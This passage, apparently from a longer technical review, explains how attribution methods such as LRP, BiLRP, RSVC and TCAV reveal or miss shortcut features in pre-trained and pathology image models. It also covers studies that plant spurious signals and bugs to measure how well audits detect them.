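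*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) therefore explained the similarity between two images instead of a class score. It was first a preprint and later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work.

### Explaining why two images are similar

If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number in the representation of image $x$, the similarity of images $x$ and $x'$ is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers:

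$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

An extension of LRP called BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of pixels, one from each image. It first runs ordinary LRP on every number in both representations. If $R_p(\Phi_k(x))$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ for the $k$-th number, then pixel $p$ in the first image and pixel $q$ in the second together receive

$$R_{pq} = \sum_k R_p\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\,R_q\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

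Suppose a representation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a truck plus 2 for a logo, and the second is 1 for a truck. Two pictures that both contain a truck and a logo each have the representation (3, 1), so their similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. BiLRP divides it like this:

| | Truck in the second picture | Logo in the second picture |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in the first picture | 2 | 2 |
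| Logo in the first picture | 2 | 4 |

The two logos contribute more than the two trucks. Without the logo in the second picture, the last column disappears and the similarity falls to 4.

Real images have too many pixel pairs to show. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 50,000 pixels each, which makes about 2.5 billion pairs. Kauffmann and colleagues add up the values within patches, leave out those close to zero, and draw the rest as lines between the two images.

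An explanation of similarity can reveal flawed features that later classifiers might use, but it can't establish which features they will use. In the example, a classifier that uses only the second number relies on the truck alone, while one that subtracts the second number from the first relies on the logo alone. The training data for the new task determines which classifier a developer gets, and the logo becomes a shortcut only if it also predicts a class in that data.

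### The shortcuts in four pre-trained models

Kauffmann and colleagues examined four pre-trained models, all in versions based on the same architecture, ResNet50.

| Model | What it learned to do | What its similarities relied on |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Match images from the internet with the text that accompanied them | A logo on pictures of garbage trucks; human faces in pictures of fish |
| PubMedCLIP | The same, with further training on radiology images and their captions | Text-like annotations on chest radiographs |
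| SimCLR | Give two altered copies of an image similar representations, and different images dissimilar ones | The bodies of people holding fish |
| Barlow Twins | Also give two altered copies similar representations, with another way of keeping all images from ending up alike | The bodies of people holding fish |

They built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP from the kind of pooled data that had misled DeGrave and colleagues' networks. All the positive radiographs came from the GitHub collection, and most of the negative ones came from a single American source. The detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. It made no mistakes on the American images. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative ones.

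That 40% is 10 of only 25 images, so the exact figure is uncertain. The heatmaps suggest that the classifier used annotations in the upper right corner of the American images as evidence against COVID-19. Negative images from GitHub had different annotations and so lacked this evidence, which would explain why they were often misclassified.

BiLRP revealed the reliance on annotations without using the diagnoses or the sources of the images. But this experiment can't show how much of the flaw came from PubMedCLIP. About 94% of the negative training images came from the American source, so learning to tell the sources apart would help any classifier fit the training data. Kauffmann and colleagues don't report a comparison with a network trained from labels on the same radiographs, or a test with the annotations removed.

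In the experiments on ordinary photographs, the researchers trained classifiers on each representation to distinguish eight ImageNet classes of truck and 16 of fish, and included a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet labels for comparison. For the trucks, they pasted a logo like the one on the garbage truck pictures onto every test image. For the fish, they selected the images in which an object detector found a person and reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person no longer predicted the kind of fish. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

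| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish with people, reweighted | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

In the truck test, CLIP was the most accurate of the four models on the original pictures, but it was the only one whose accuracy fell by more than a point when every picture had a logo. With the logo, 55.1% of its mistakes were other kinds of trucks that it classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. Anders and colleagues had found the same watermark in VGG16's heatmaps, but adding it to every image caused few mistakes there. A shortcut that has little effect on one network can therefore lower another's accuracy by several points.

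The fish result is harder to interpret. For all four models, including the one trained on labels, the original accuracy was higher than the accuracy on pictures with people and on pictures without them. The original accuracy is an average over these two groups, so the reweighting itself must have lowered the scores, and some of the drop may only mean that it gave more weight to difficult fish. Barlow Twins provides the best evidence of a shortcut, because it was the only model that did worse on pictures with people than on pictures without them. When Barlow Twins and SimCLR misclassified pictures with people, more than 70% of their wrong answers were from the six classes where people appear most often, compared with 55.4% for the model trained on labels.

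Classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins still reached about 80% accuracy on 16 kinds of fish in pictures without people, so Kauffmann and colleagues' description of the pre-trained models as unresponsive to fish features is too strong for the classifiers. The models' representations must contain a lot of information about fish, even if it contributes little to the similarity of two pictures.

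### Is the learning method responsible?

In most of the earlier cases, the shortcut came from the training data. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that in these models the learning method matters more, because it makes some features prominent and suppresses others. CLIP is trained to match pictures with text, and writing or a face in a picture often helps identify the right text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to recognise that two random crops come from the same picture. A person in the middle usually appears in both crops, but a logo in the corner is often missing from one.

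This explanation fits the pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the internet, so its data differed as well as its objective. The model trained on labels isn't a neutral baseline for the fish either, because its ImageNet labels include these classes of fish. A cleaner test would train the same architecture on the same captioned pictures several times, changing only the objective.

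The same study examines anomaly detectors for factory products in a more controlled comparison. These detectors learn from photographs of flawless products and give a high score to anything that looks different. One simple detector compares a new photograph with the training photographs pixel by pixel, raises each difference to a power $p$, adds up the results, and bases its score on the closest matches. LRP showed that part of the score came from fine detail, such as specks and wood grain, instead of the defects.

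How much this detail matters depends on $p$. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 1, and harmless noise changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each. With $p$ = 1, the defect adds 1 to the distance and the noise adds 10. With $p$ = 2, each adds 1. With $p$ = 4, the defect still adds 1, but the noise adds only 0.01.

To test the detectors, Kauffmann and colleagues replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with software that also smooths them slightly. The smoothing improves the images but removes the fine detail. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, fell from 0.93 to 0.74 with $p$ = 1, from 0.92 to 0.80 with $p$ = 2, and from 0.91 to 0.83 with $p$ = 4. With $p$ = 2, the detector missed 4% of defects before the change and 26% after it. All three detectors received the same photographs, so the differences between them must come from the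 method.

PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares features from a pre-trained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the images before training and testing raised its score on the smoothed photographs to 0.96.

### Repairing the representation itself

Kauffmann and colleagues also tried to remove CLIP's sensitivity to text. In an early layer, they switched off the feature maps (the outputs of individual filters) that responded most strongly to text, then trained the truck classifier on the altered representation.

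| Feature maps removed | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five maps that respond to text almost eliminated the effect of the logo without lowering accuracy on ordinary pictures, which supports the explanation from BiLRP. Removing 20 maps also made the classifier worse on ordinary pictures.

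The researchers prefer repairing the pre-trained model because developers would otherwise have to repeat the repair for every new classifier. But a feature that is a shortcut for one task may be necessary for another, as text is for a classifier of road signs. The published results for the altered CLIP cover only trucks. Before replacing a shared model, its developers would have to test the repair on the other tasks that depend on it.

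### When two models look at the same place

Like an ordinary heatmap, BiLRP shows where the model responds but not what it recognises there. A line between two fishermen's faces could mean that the model responds to faces, to skin colour or to hats. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists other things that attribution methods can miss, including a model's sensitivity to an object's size, position or colour profile. A heatmap also can't highlight a feature that is absent from the image.

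Two networks can therefore have nearly the same heatmap yet respond to different things. To find such differences, *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares networks by their concepts, which it defines as groups of images that produce similar activations in a network.

The RSVC method takes all the images that either network assigns to a given class and cuts them into patches. For each network, it describes the activations of every patch as a mixture of ten recurring patterns, called concepts, with a coefficient for the strength of each concept in the patch. A person can see roughly what a concept stands for by looking at the patches where it is strongest.

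RSVC next tests whether the second network has the same information. It fits a linear model that predicts a concept's coefficients in the first network from the second network's activations, with a penalty that favours using few units. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients. A score near 1 means the second network also represents the concept, while a score near 0 means the linear model could not predict the coefficients from that network's activations.

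Kondapaneni and colleagues checked the method on two bird classifiers with a known difference. One was trained on pictures in which a pink square usually appeared with the common eider, a duck. The other was trained with the square on half of the pictures of every class, so the square didn't help tell the classes apart. Both classifiers were right about 34% of the time. The first had a concept for the pink square, which had a similarity score of about zero in the second. Two other concepts matched well.

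An unmatched concept may still have no effect on the answers, so RSVC also includes a replacement test:

1. It takes the first network's coefficients for every patch and replaces those of one concept with the values predicted from the second network.
2. It rebuilds the first network's activations from the altered coefficients.
3. It runs the first network's final layer on these activations and records the predicted class.
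4. It repeats this with values predicted from the first network's own activations, and counts how often the two predictions agree.

The fourth step is a control, because even a network's own activations don't predict its coefficients perfectly.

For example, suppose the first network computes its "barbell" score by doubling the value of its "hands" concept and adding the value of its "weight plates" concept, and the best competing class has a score of 4. A patch with 2 for hands and 1 for plates scores 5, so the network predicts a barbell. If the hands value predicted from the second network is only 1, the score falls to 3 and the prediction changes. If instead the plates value were replaced with 0.5, the score would fall only to 4.5 and the prediction would stay the same.

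Kondapaneni and colleagues applied RSVC to four pairs of networks. Most concepts had similarity scores above 0.6. Replacing a less similar concept changed the predictions more often, but only if the concept was important to the first network. Three of the four pairs had some concepts of low or medium similarity that mattered considerably to the predictions.

A ResNet50 concept for barbells responded to hands and arms lifting a weight. Predictions of its values from a small vision transformer were too high for weight plates and gym equipment, and too low for people around the equipment. The two networks had about the same overall accuracy on ImageNet, so comparing their scores would not have revealed this difference.

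The replacement test shows that the first network's predictions depend on information that the linear model could not find in the second, but not that the second network makes different mistakes for this reason or that the concept is a shortcut. Hands often appear with barbells, just as people appear with some kinds of fish. Testing both networks on pictures of barbells that nobody is lifting would show whether the ResNet50 relies too much on the hands.

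### One list of concepts for several models

RSVC extracts concepts from each network separately and then tries to match them. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead learn a single list of 6,144 concepts for three models. The models are DINOv2, trained on images alone, SigLIP, trained on images and text, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. In each training step, they describe one model's activations with a few concepts from the list and use these concepts to reconstruct the activations of all three models.

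To measure whether the models share a concept, the researchers count how often it is active in each and compute the entropy of these counts on a scale from 0 to 1. A concept scores 1 if it is active equally often in all three models, and 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third. The scores peaked at 1 and around 0.6, with more than 1,000 concepts at the upper peak. Few were close to 0, the score of a concept active in only one model.

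The concepts found only in DINOv2 included converging perspective lines and tilted views, and SigLIP had its own concepts related to text. The SigLIP result fits the finding about CLIP, since both models learned by matching images with text.

However, the list depends on how the researchers train the method. Only 23% to 38% of its concepts closely matched a concept that the same kind of method found when trained on a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues also measure a concept's importance by how much it contributes to reconstructing the activations. This differs from the replacement test because a concept can be essential for the reconstruction without influencing a classifier.

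### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from stained slices of tissue, which hospitals scan as very large images. Several groups have trained general-purpose models on these scans. Hospitals use different stains and scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the PathoROB benchmark showed that these differences still affected the representations of 20 models across 34 medical centres.

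In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether these traces of the hospital also mislead classifiers built on the models. They ran six pathology models with frozen weights on four datasets, each with two diagnoses and slides from two centres. They cut each slide into patches, computed a representation of every patch, and trained a small network to combine the representations into one diagnosis.

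They then varied how strongly the centre predicted the diagnosis in the training data, while keeping the number of slides the same. They measured this with Cramér's V, which is 0 if centre and diagnosis are unrelated and 1 if each centre supplies only one diagnosis. For example, V is 0.5 if two centres each supply 100 slides, and 75 from one and 25 from the other are malignant. The test slides always had a V of 0, so a classifier that had learned to recognise the centre would do worse on them. They trained classifiers at five values of V from 0 to 1, with ten random selections of slides for each of five test sets.

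Their summary measure is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. The table gives this area in percent for the simpler of two ways of combining patches. CONCH and KEEP learned from images and text, and the other four models learned from images alone.

| Model | Skin | Breast, lymph nodes | Breast, tumour type | Lung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.42 | 79.06 | 88.77 | 83.76 | 85.00 |
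| KEEP | 81.99 | 54.76 | 85.69 | 83.35 | 76.45 |
| Virchow2 | 88.63 | 65.49 | 66.58 | 68.01 | 72.18 |
| UNI2 | 87.55 | 63.58 | 67.23 | 69.05 | 71.85 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.89 | 56.16 | 65.21 | 67.41 | 67.67 |
| Kaiko | 82.80 | 61.57 | 61.69 | 63.02 | 67.27 |

Accuracy generally fell as V rose. On breast tumour types, CONCH and KEEP lost much less accuracy than the other models, even at high values of V. Their representations also contained the weakest traces of the centre, while Kaiko's contained the strongest. Learning from text had made CLIP sensitive to logos, but it may have helped CONCH and KEEP, perhaps because a caption is more likely to describe the tissue than the scanner.

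Two models are too few to establish this, since they differ from the other four in more than their use of text. KEEP also had the lowest score on the lymph nodes. The area combines accuracy with robustness, so a low value can result from low accuracy or low robustness. A classifier whose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 50% over the range of V gets 70, as does one with 70% accuracy at every value of V.

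Carretero and colleagues don't report whether any of the models saw the test slides in pre-training, which could also raise a score. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines this kind of overlap in patients and institutions for pathology models that use text. It warns that a contaminated benchmark can't show whether a model is reasoning about an image or retrieving a memorised report.

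Carretero and colleagues also tried to remove the traces with ComBat, a standard correction that adjusts the average and spread of each number in the representation for each centre. It lowered the area in 34 of 48 combinations of model, dataset and way of combining patches, by up to 8.48 points, and raised it in 14, by up to 7.84 points. If one centre supplies most of the malignant slides, part of the difference between centres comes from the disease, and the correction may remove that too.

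This design gives good evidence that the classifiers relied on the centre, because the researchers changed only the centre's relation to the diagnosis. But they computed no heatmaps, so the results don't show whether the classifiers used the stain, the scanner or something else. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) examined one possible cause, visible scanner marks, which reviewers found on 28 slides. On such slides, it measured how much a tumour classifier depended on regions that software had classified as mostly background. Its researchers don't treat the result as a causal test of the marks, because they chose the regions by the software's prediction rather than by the outlines of the marks.

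*Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (Schnorrenberg, Ernsting and colleagues, 2026) recommends a simpler control for any pathology benchmark, measuring how well the origin of the slides alone predicts the diagnosis. A classifier that does no better than this baseline may have learned nothing about the disease.

Some classifiers take both an image and a text as input. To find which of the two determined a prediction, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) edits the image or the text until the prediction changes. Even when the image determined the prediction, the model may not have used valid evidence in it. The method can flag inputs where the balance between image and text is unusual, but it may miss a shortcut that the model uses on most inputs, because the balance would then look normal.

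## Tests with shortcuts and bugs planted on purpose

Most of the flaws described so far are known because someone saw something odd in a heatmap and confirmed it. Flaws that nobody notices don't get published, and researchers have little reason to write about an odd heatmap that turned out to mean nothing. The published cases therefore show that audits can find flaws, but not how often audits miss them or raise false alarms.

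Suppose an auditor checks 100 models, of which 20 rely on a shortcut. The auditor flags 15 of these 20, but also 24 of the 80 sound models. The auditor has therefore missed a quarter of the flawed models, and only 15 of the 39 warnings, or 38%, are right. Readers can't calculate either figure from the 15 successes alone. Calculating them requires models whose flaws are already known, and the easiest way to get such models is to plant the flaws.

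### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in three sets of images. They trained networks to sort hand radiographs into five stages of growth, knee radiographs into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each experiment, they added a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the hand radiographs, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

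A network trained on such images may or may not learn the shortcut, so the researchers measured how much each one relied on it. If $j$ is the class with the signal, a network's spurious score is

$$P\big(\text{prediction with the signal} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without the signal} \neq j\big)$$

Suppose a network places 200 untagged hand radiographs in the four classes other than pre-puberty. If pasting in the tag moves 180 of them to the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

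These limits make it clear which networks have the flaw, but they exclude networks with scores in between. A classifier that uses a tag along with several valid features might score 0.4. The classifier that used the horse tag also relied on hurdles, so it could well have scored in that range. Partial reliance is probably harder to detect, so the results below may be too favourable to the explanation methods.

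### Measuring detection and false alarms

The researchers tested four attribution methods: gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The researchers compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

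| Measure | Heatmaps from | Compared with | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network, images with the signal | An ideal heatmap showing only the signal | The method finds the shortcut |
| Cause for concern | Spurious network, images without the signal | Normal network, same images | Nothing in the heatmap would warn the auditor |
| False alarm | Normal network, images with the signal | Spurious network, same images | The method may accuse a sound network |

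The next table gives the results for the tag and then for the blur.

| Images | Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
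| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.46 / 0.36 |
| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.47 / 0.38 |
| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.45 / 0.33 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.58 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.41 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 0.56 |
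| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.68 / 0.47 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

All four methods found the tag at least moderately well when the image contained it, although scores were lower for knees. None found the blur reliably. Adebayo and colleagues describe the results for the stripe as similar to those for the tag, and an appendix table gives similarities of 0.59 to 0.89 with the ideal heatmap for the hand radiographs. The same appendix also gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the known-signal comparison for blurred hands, far above the 0.13 to 0.21 shown here. Adebayo and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it is uncertain exactly how badly the methods failed on blur.

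The false alarms are a more serious problem for anyone comparing models. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal networks' heatmaps with the ideal heatmap that shows only the tag. For gradients on dogs, the similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the networks that relied on the tag. For SmoothGrad on knees, it was 0.48 for the normal networks and 0.49 for those that relied on the tag. The gap was clearer for integrated gradients on hands, at 0.46 and 0.67. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore weak evidence by itself that a network relies on the tag. Pasting the tag into images would show that the normal networks don't rely on it, because their predictions rarely change.

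The cause-for-concern results don't fully support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the methods give no warning when the signal is unknown and absent from the images. For gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks did differ, with similarities of only 0.22 to 0.42, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb.

This difference might not come from the shortcut, because two normal networks with different random seeds might also have a similarity of about 0.4. The researchers trained five networks for each condition but don't report how similar the normal ones were to each other.

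### Naming concepts and ranking training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user chooses, such as a wrist or a hospital tag. The user collects images that show the concept, and a linear classifier gives a direction for it, as in the repair method of Anders and colleagues. TCAV then measures how the class score changes along that direction.

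When the researchers tested for the tag or the stripe, TCAV detected that the networks relied on it. It did not detect the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal networks. However, TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

Another method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses these as the concepts, so nobody has to name concepts. It can reveal a tag only if the tag is a segment of its own. In the test, this happened in only 25% of the examples, and segmentation did not work for the stripe or the blur.

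The third kind of explanation uses influence functions, which estimate how much the network's error on a test image would change if a training image had more weight. When a test image had the signal, more of the spurious networks' most influential training images had it too. An auditor who already suspected the tag could use this to confirm the suspicion.

But the same ranking could also mislead someone who didn't suspect the flaw. A common measure of a ranking's quality is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose in the spurious networks because a tag that occurs in only one class links the images of that class, so the flaw makes the ranking look better.

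### What 200 participants concluded

To see whether people could use these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate networks that classified dog breeds. The researchers told one of two groups that the network might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the predictions, then rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

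| Explanation | Not told: normal | Not told: spurious | Told: normal | Told: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject the spurious networks with any method, while those who had been warned rejected them only with TCAV. The researchers limit the TCAV result to visible signals.

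Participants who had not been warned gave the spurious networks a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one, and the differences were statistically significant. But with influential training images, their median rating of the normal networks was also 3, so these explanations may have made them more cautious in general. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so it would not stop anyone from using the network.

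A one-point difference in these medians calls for caution, because the warned participants who saw only predictions gave the spurious networks a higher median rating than the normal ones, and explanations can't have caused that. The study also used only dog photographs. A radiologist who knows what matters in a hand radiograph might notice a suspicious tag more easily, or be more willing to trust a network whose predictions are right.

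### Can a program find what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that these measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between different kinds of explanation. They made artificial heatmaps for a simple task in which a stripe was the shortcut. Perfect heatmaps had a known-signal score of 1.000, but heatmaps of random noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023. The same index can therefore give very different values for noise, probably depending on how the heatmaps are scaled and what they are compared with. A score means little without a baseline for the same setting.

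Their alternative is to train a classifier that takes one explanation at a time and predicts whether the network that produced it relies on the planted signal. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from new networks, where 50% is no better than guessing.

The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of spurious and normal networks, a guess has a loss of 1 bit. For a classifier that makes the best possible use of the explanations, the average loss is

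$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two kinds of network. It is 0 if both kinds produce the same explanations equally often and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Suppose a bright corner appears in 80% of the heatmaps from spurious networks and 20% of those from normal ones, and nothing else differs. The best classifier is right 80% of the time, its loss is 0.72 bits and the divergence is 0.28. Real classifiers usually fell too far short of the best possible loss for this estimate to be reliable, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

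For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They used 70 of each to train the classifier and 30 to test it. The explanations were integrated gradients heatmaps, influential training images and concepts extracted from inside the network. The table gives the accuracy on all the test images and, for the heatmaps, also on images that had no signal and belonged to other classes.

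| Images | Signal | Heatmaps | Heatmaps, other classes without the signal | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes (rendered solids) | Square | 100% | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
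| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 98.4% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Heatmaps clearly contain information about the shortcut, or at least about whether the network was trained with it. In the artificial test, perfect heatmaps scored only 49.2% on images without the signal, as expected, because a network has no reason to highlight a missing stripe in a class that never had one. The most surprising result is that real heatmaps scored close to 100% on such images in 3dshapes, so the classifier must have used something other than a bright square or stripe.

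Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that these heatmaps show nothing obvious that a person could use. A program, however, can combine thousands of differences that are each too small to see. Suppose the average pixel value is 0.50 in one kind of heatmap and 0.51 in the other, and pixels vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two kinds look the same to a person. But if the pixels vary independently, the average of a 64 by 64 pixel heatmap has a standard error of 0.1/64, or about 0.0016. The difference of 0.01 is more than six times as large, so a program can almost always tell which kind it has.

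The result is therefore compatible with the study of 200 participants, which tested whether people could recognise the flaw. Each classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had prepared for one signal, and the test networks had the same signal, so the classifiers aren't ready-made detectors for unknown flaws. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a square is the shortcut has no reason to train 70 networks that rely on one. Training a classifier on networks that rely on squares and testing it on networks that rely on stripes would show whether different shortcuts change explanations in similar ways. If they do, the method might work on flaws that nobody has identified beforehand.

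The networks also differed in their training data, and the classifier could have recognised any consistent effect of that difference. A useful control would be to train networks on images with the signal in every class, so that they are exposed to it but relying on it doesn't help them tell the classes apart.

### Wrong labels and damaged weights

An audit may also have to find bugs that aren't shortcuts. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of bug and tested 15 attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, on image-classifying networks.

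In their shortcut test, every bird had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of background-only pictures correctly, so it had learned the shortcut. The researchers compared each explanation method's heatmaps with two versions of the correct answer. The first put all the relevance on the background. The second also weighted the background by the method's own heatmap for a picture without the animal. Measured against the second version, every method did well, with similarities from 0.78 to 0.98.

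The first standard ranked the methods differently. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, had the highest similarity under the second standard, at 0.98, but only 0.075 under the first. Thirteen of the other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and one scored 0.063. The second standard is lenient because it partly compares each method with itself. The choice of what counts as a correct heatmap can decide which method looks best, even when the flaw is planted.

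To test for mislabelled data, the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images. They then compared the heatmaps for an image from two networks, one trained with its correct label and one with the wrong label. The two heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 for all the methods, so they gave little sign of the bug. This is not surprising, because a heatmap shows which parts of the image the network used, and a network that learns to call a particular dog a bird may still use the dog's head to do it.

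Methods that point back to training examples are better suited to finding wrong labels. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which influence functions helped researchers find training examples whose labels had been deliberately changed. The paper also proposes measuring success by how much the model improves after people relabel the examples they find. A rating of how trustworthy a model seems doesn't measure this improvement.

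In another test, the 2020 study replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the top layer. Some methods, including one version of LRP, produced nearly the same heatmaps after the upper layers had changed, so their heatmaps would not reveal this kind of damage.

The researchers also ran pictures of clothing through networks trained on something else, such as handwritten digits. The gradient heatmaps from the digit network and the clothing network had a visual similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.001. Heatmaps can therefore score as similar on the index, and sometimes look alike to a person, even when their pixel rankings are unrelated. This is another reason to be cautious about the 2022 results, which also depend on visual similarity.

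In a study with 54 participants, the median rating for the network with the background shortcut was 2 with gradients or SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal network. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the flawed network did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. They rejected the networks with wrong labels or random weights more firmly, mainly because they could recognise dog breeds themselves and see that the predictions were wrong. A shortcut is harder to find by checking predictions because the predictions on familiar data are usually right.

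### When measures of heatmap quality disagree

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, found that different measures can contradict each other about the same heatmap. They added a ball to every cat picture but no dog pictures, then trained EfficientNet and MobileNet with and without the ball. When the test pictures had no ball, the accuracy of the models trained with it fell from 99% to 74% for EfficientNet and from 97% to 80% for MobileNet.

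One of their measures was relevance mass accuracy, the share of all relevance that falls on an object. In the biased networks, the share on the cat fell from about 0.7–0.9 to 0.2–0.5, and the share on the ball rose from at most about 0.1 to as much as 0.8, which correctly revealed the shortcut. For dogs, the share on the animal hardly changed, so the heatmaps looked as sound as before.

They also ran the perturbation check. The table shows the average drop in score for LRP and Grad-CAM, with replacement in random order for comparison.

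| Network | LRP, cats | LRP, dogs | Grad-CAM, cats | Grad-CAM, dogs | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, with the ball | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet, with the ball | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| EfficientNet, no bias | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet, no bias | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

For the biased EfficientNet, destroying the most relevant parts of the dog pictures had no effect, although most of the relevance was on the dog. This may be because the network has only two classes, so it can output "cat" when it detects a ball and "dog" otherwise, without recognising a dog. The attribution method still has to assign the relevance to some part of the picture, and assigning it to the dog makes the network look trustworthy.

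The unbiased networks show the reverse. Destroying the relevant parts affected the classification of dogs but hardly affected that of cats, which suggests that the networks recognised dogs and treated everything else as a cat. Even without a planted flaw, a heatmap that covers the right animal doesn't show that the network needs that animal to make its prediction.

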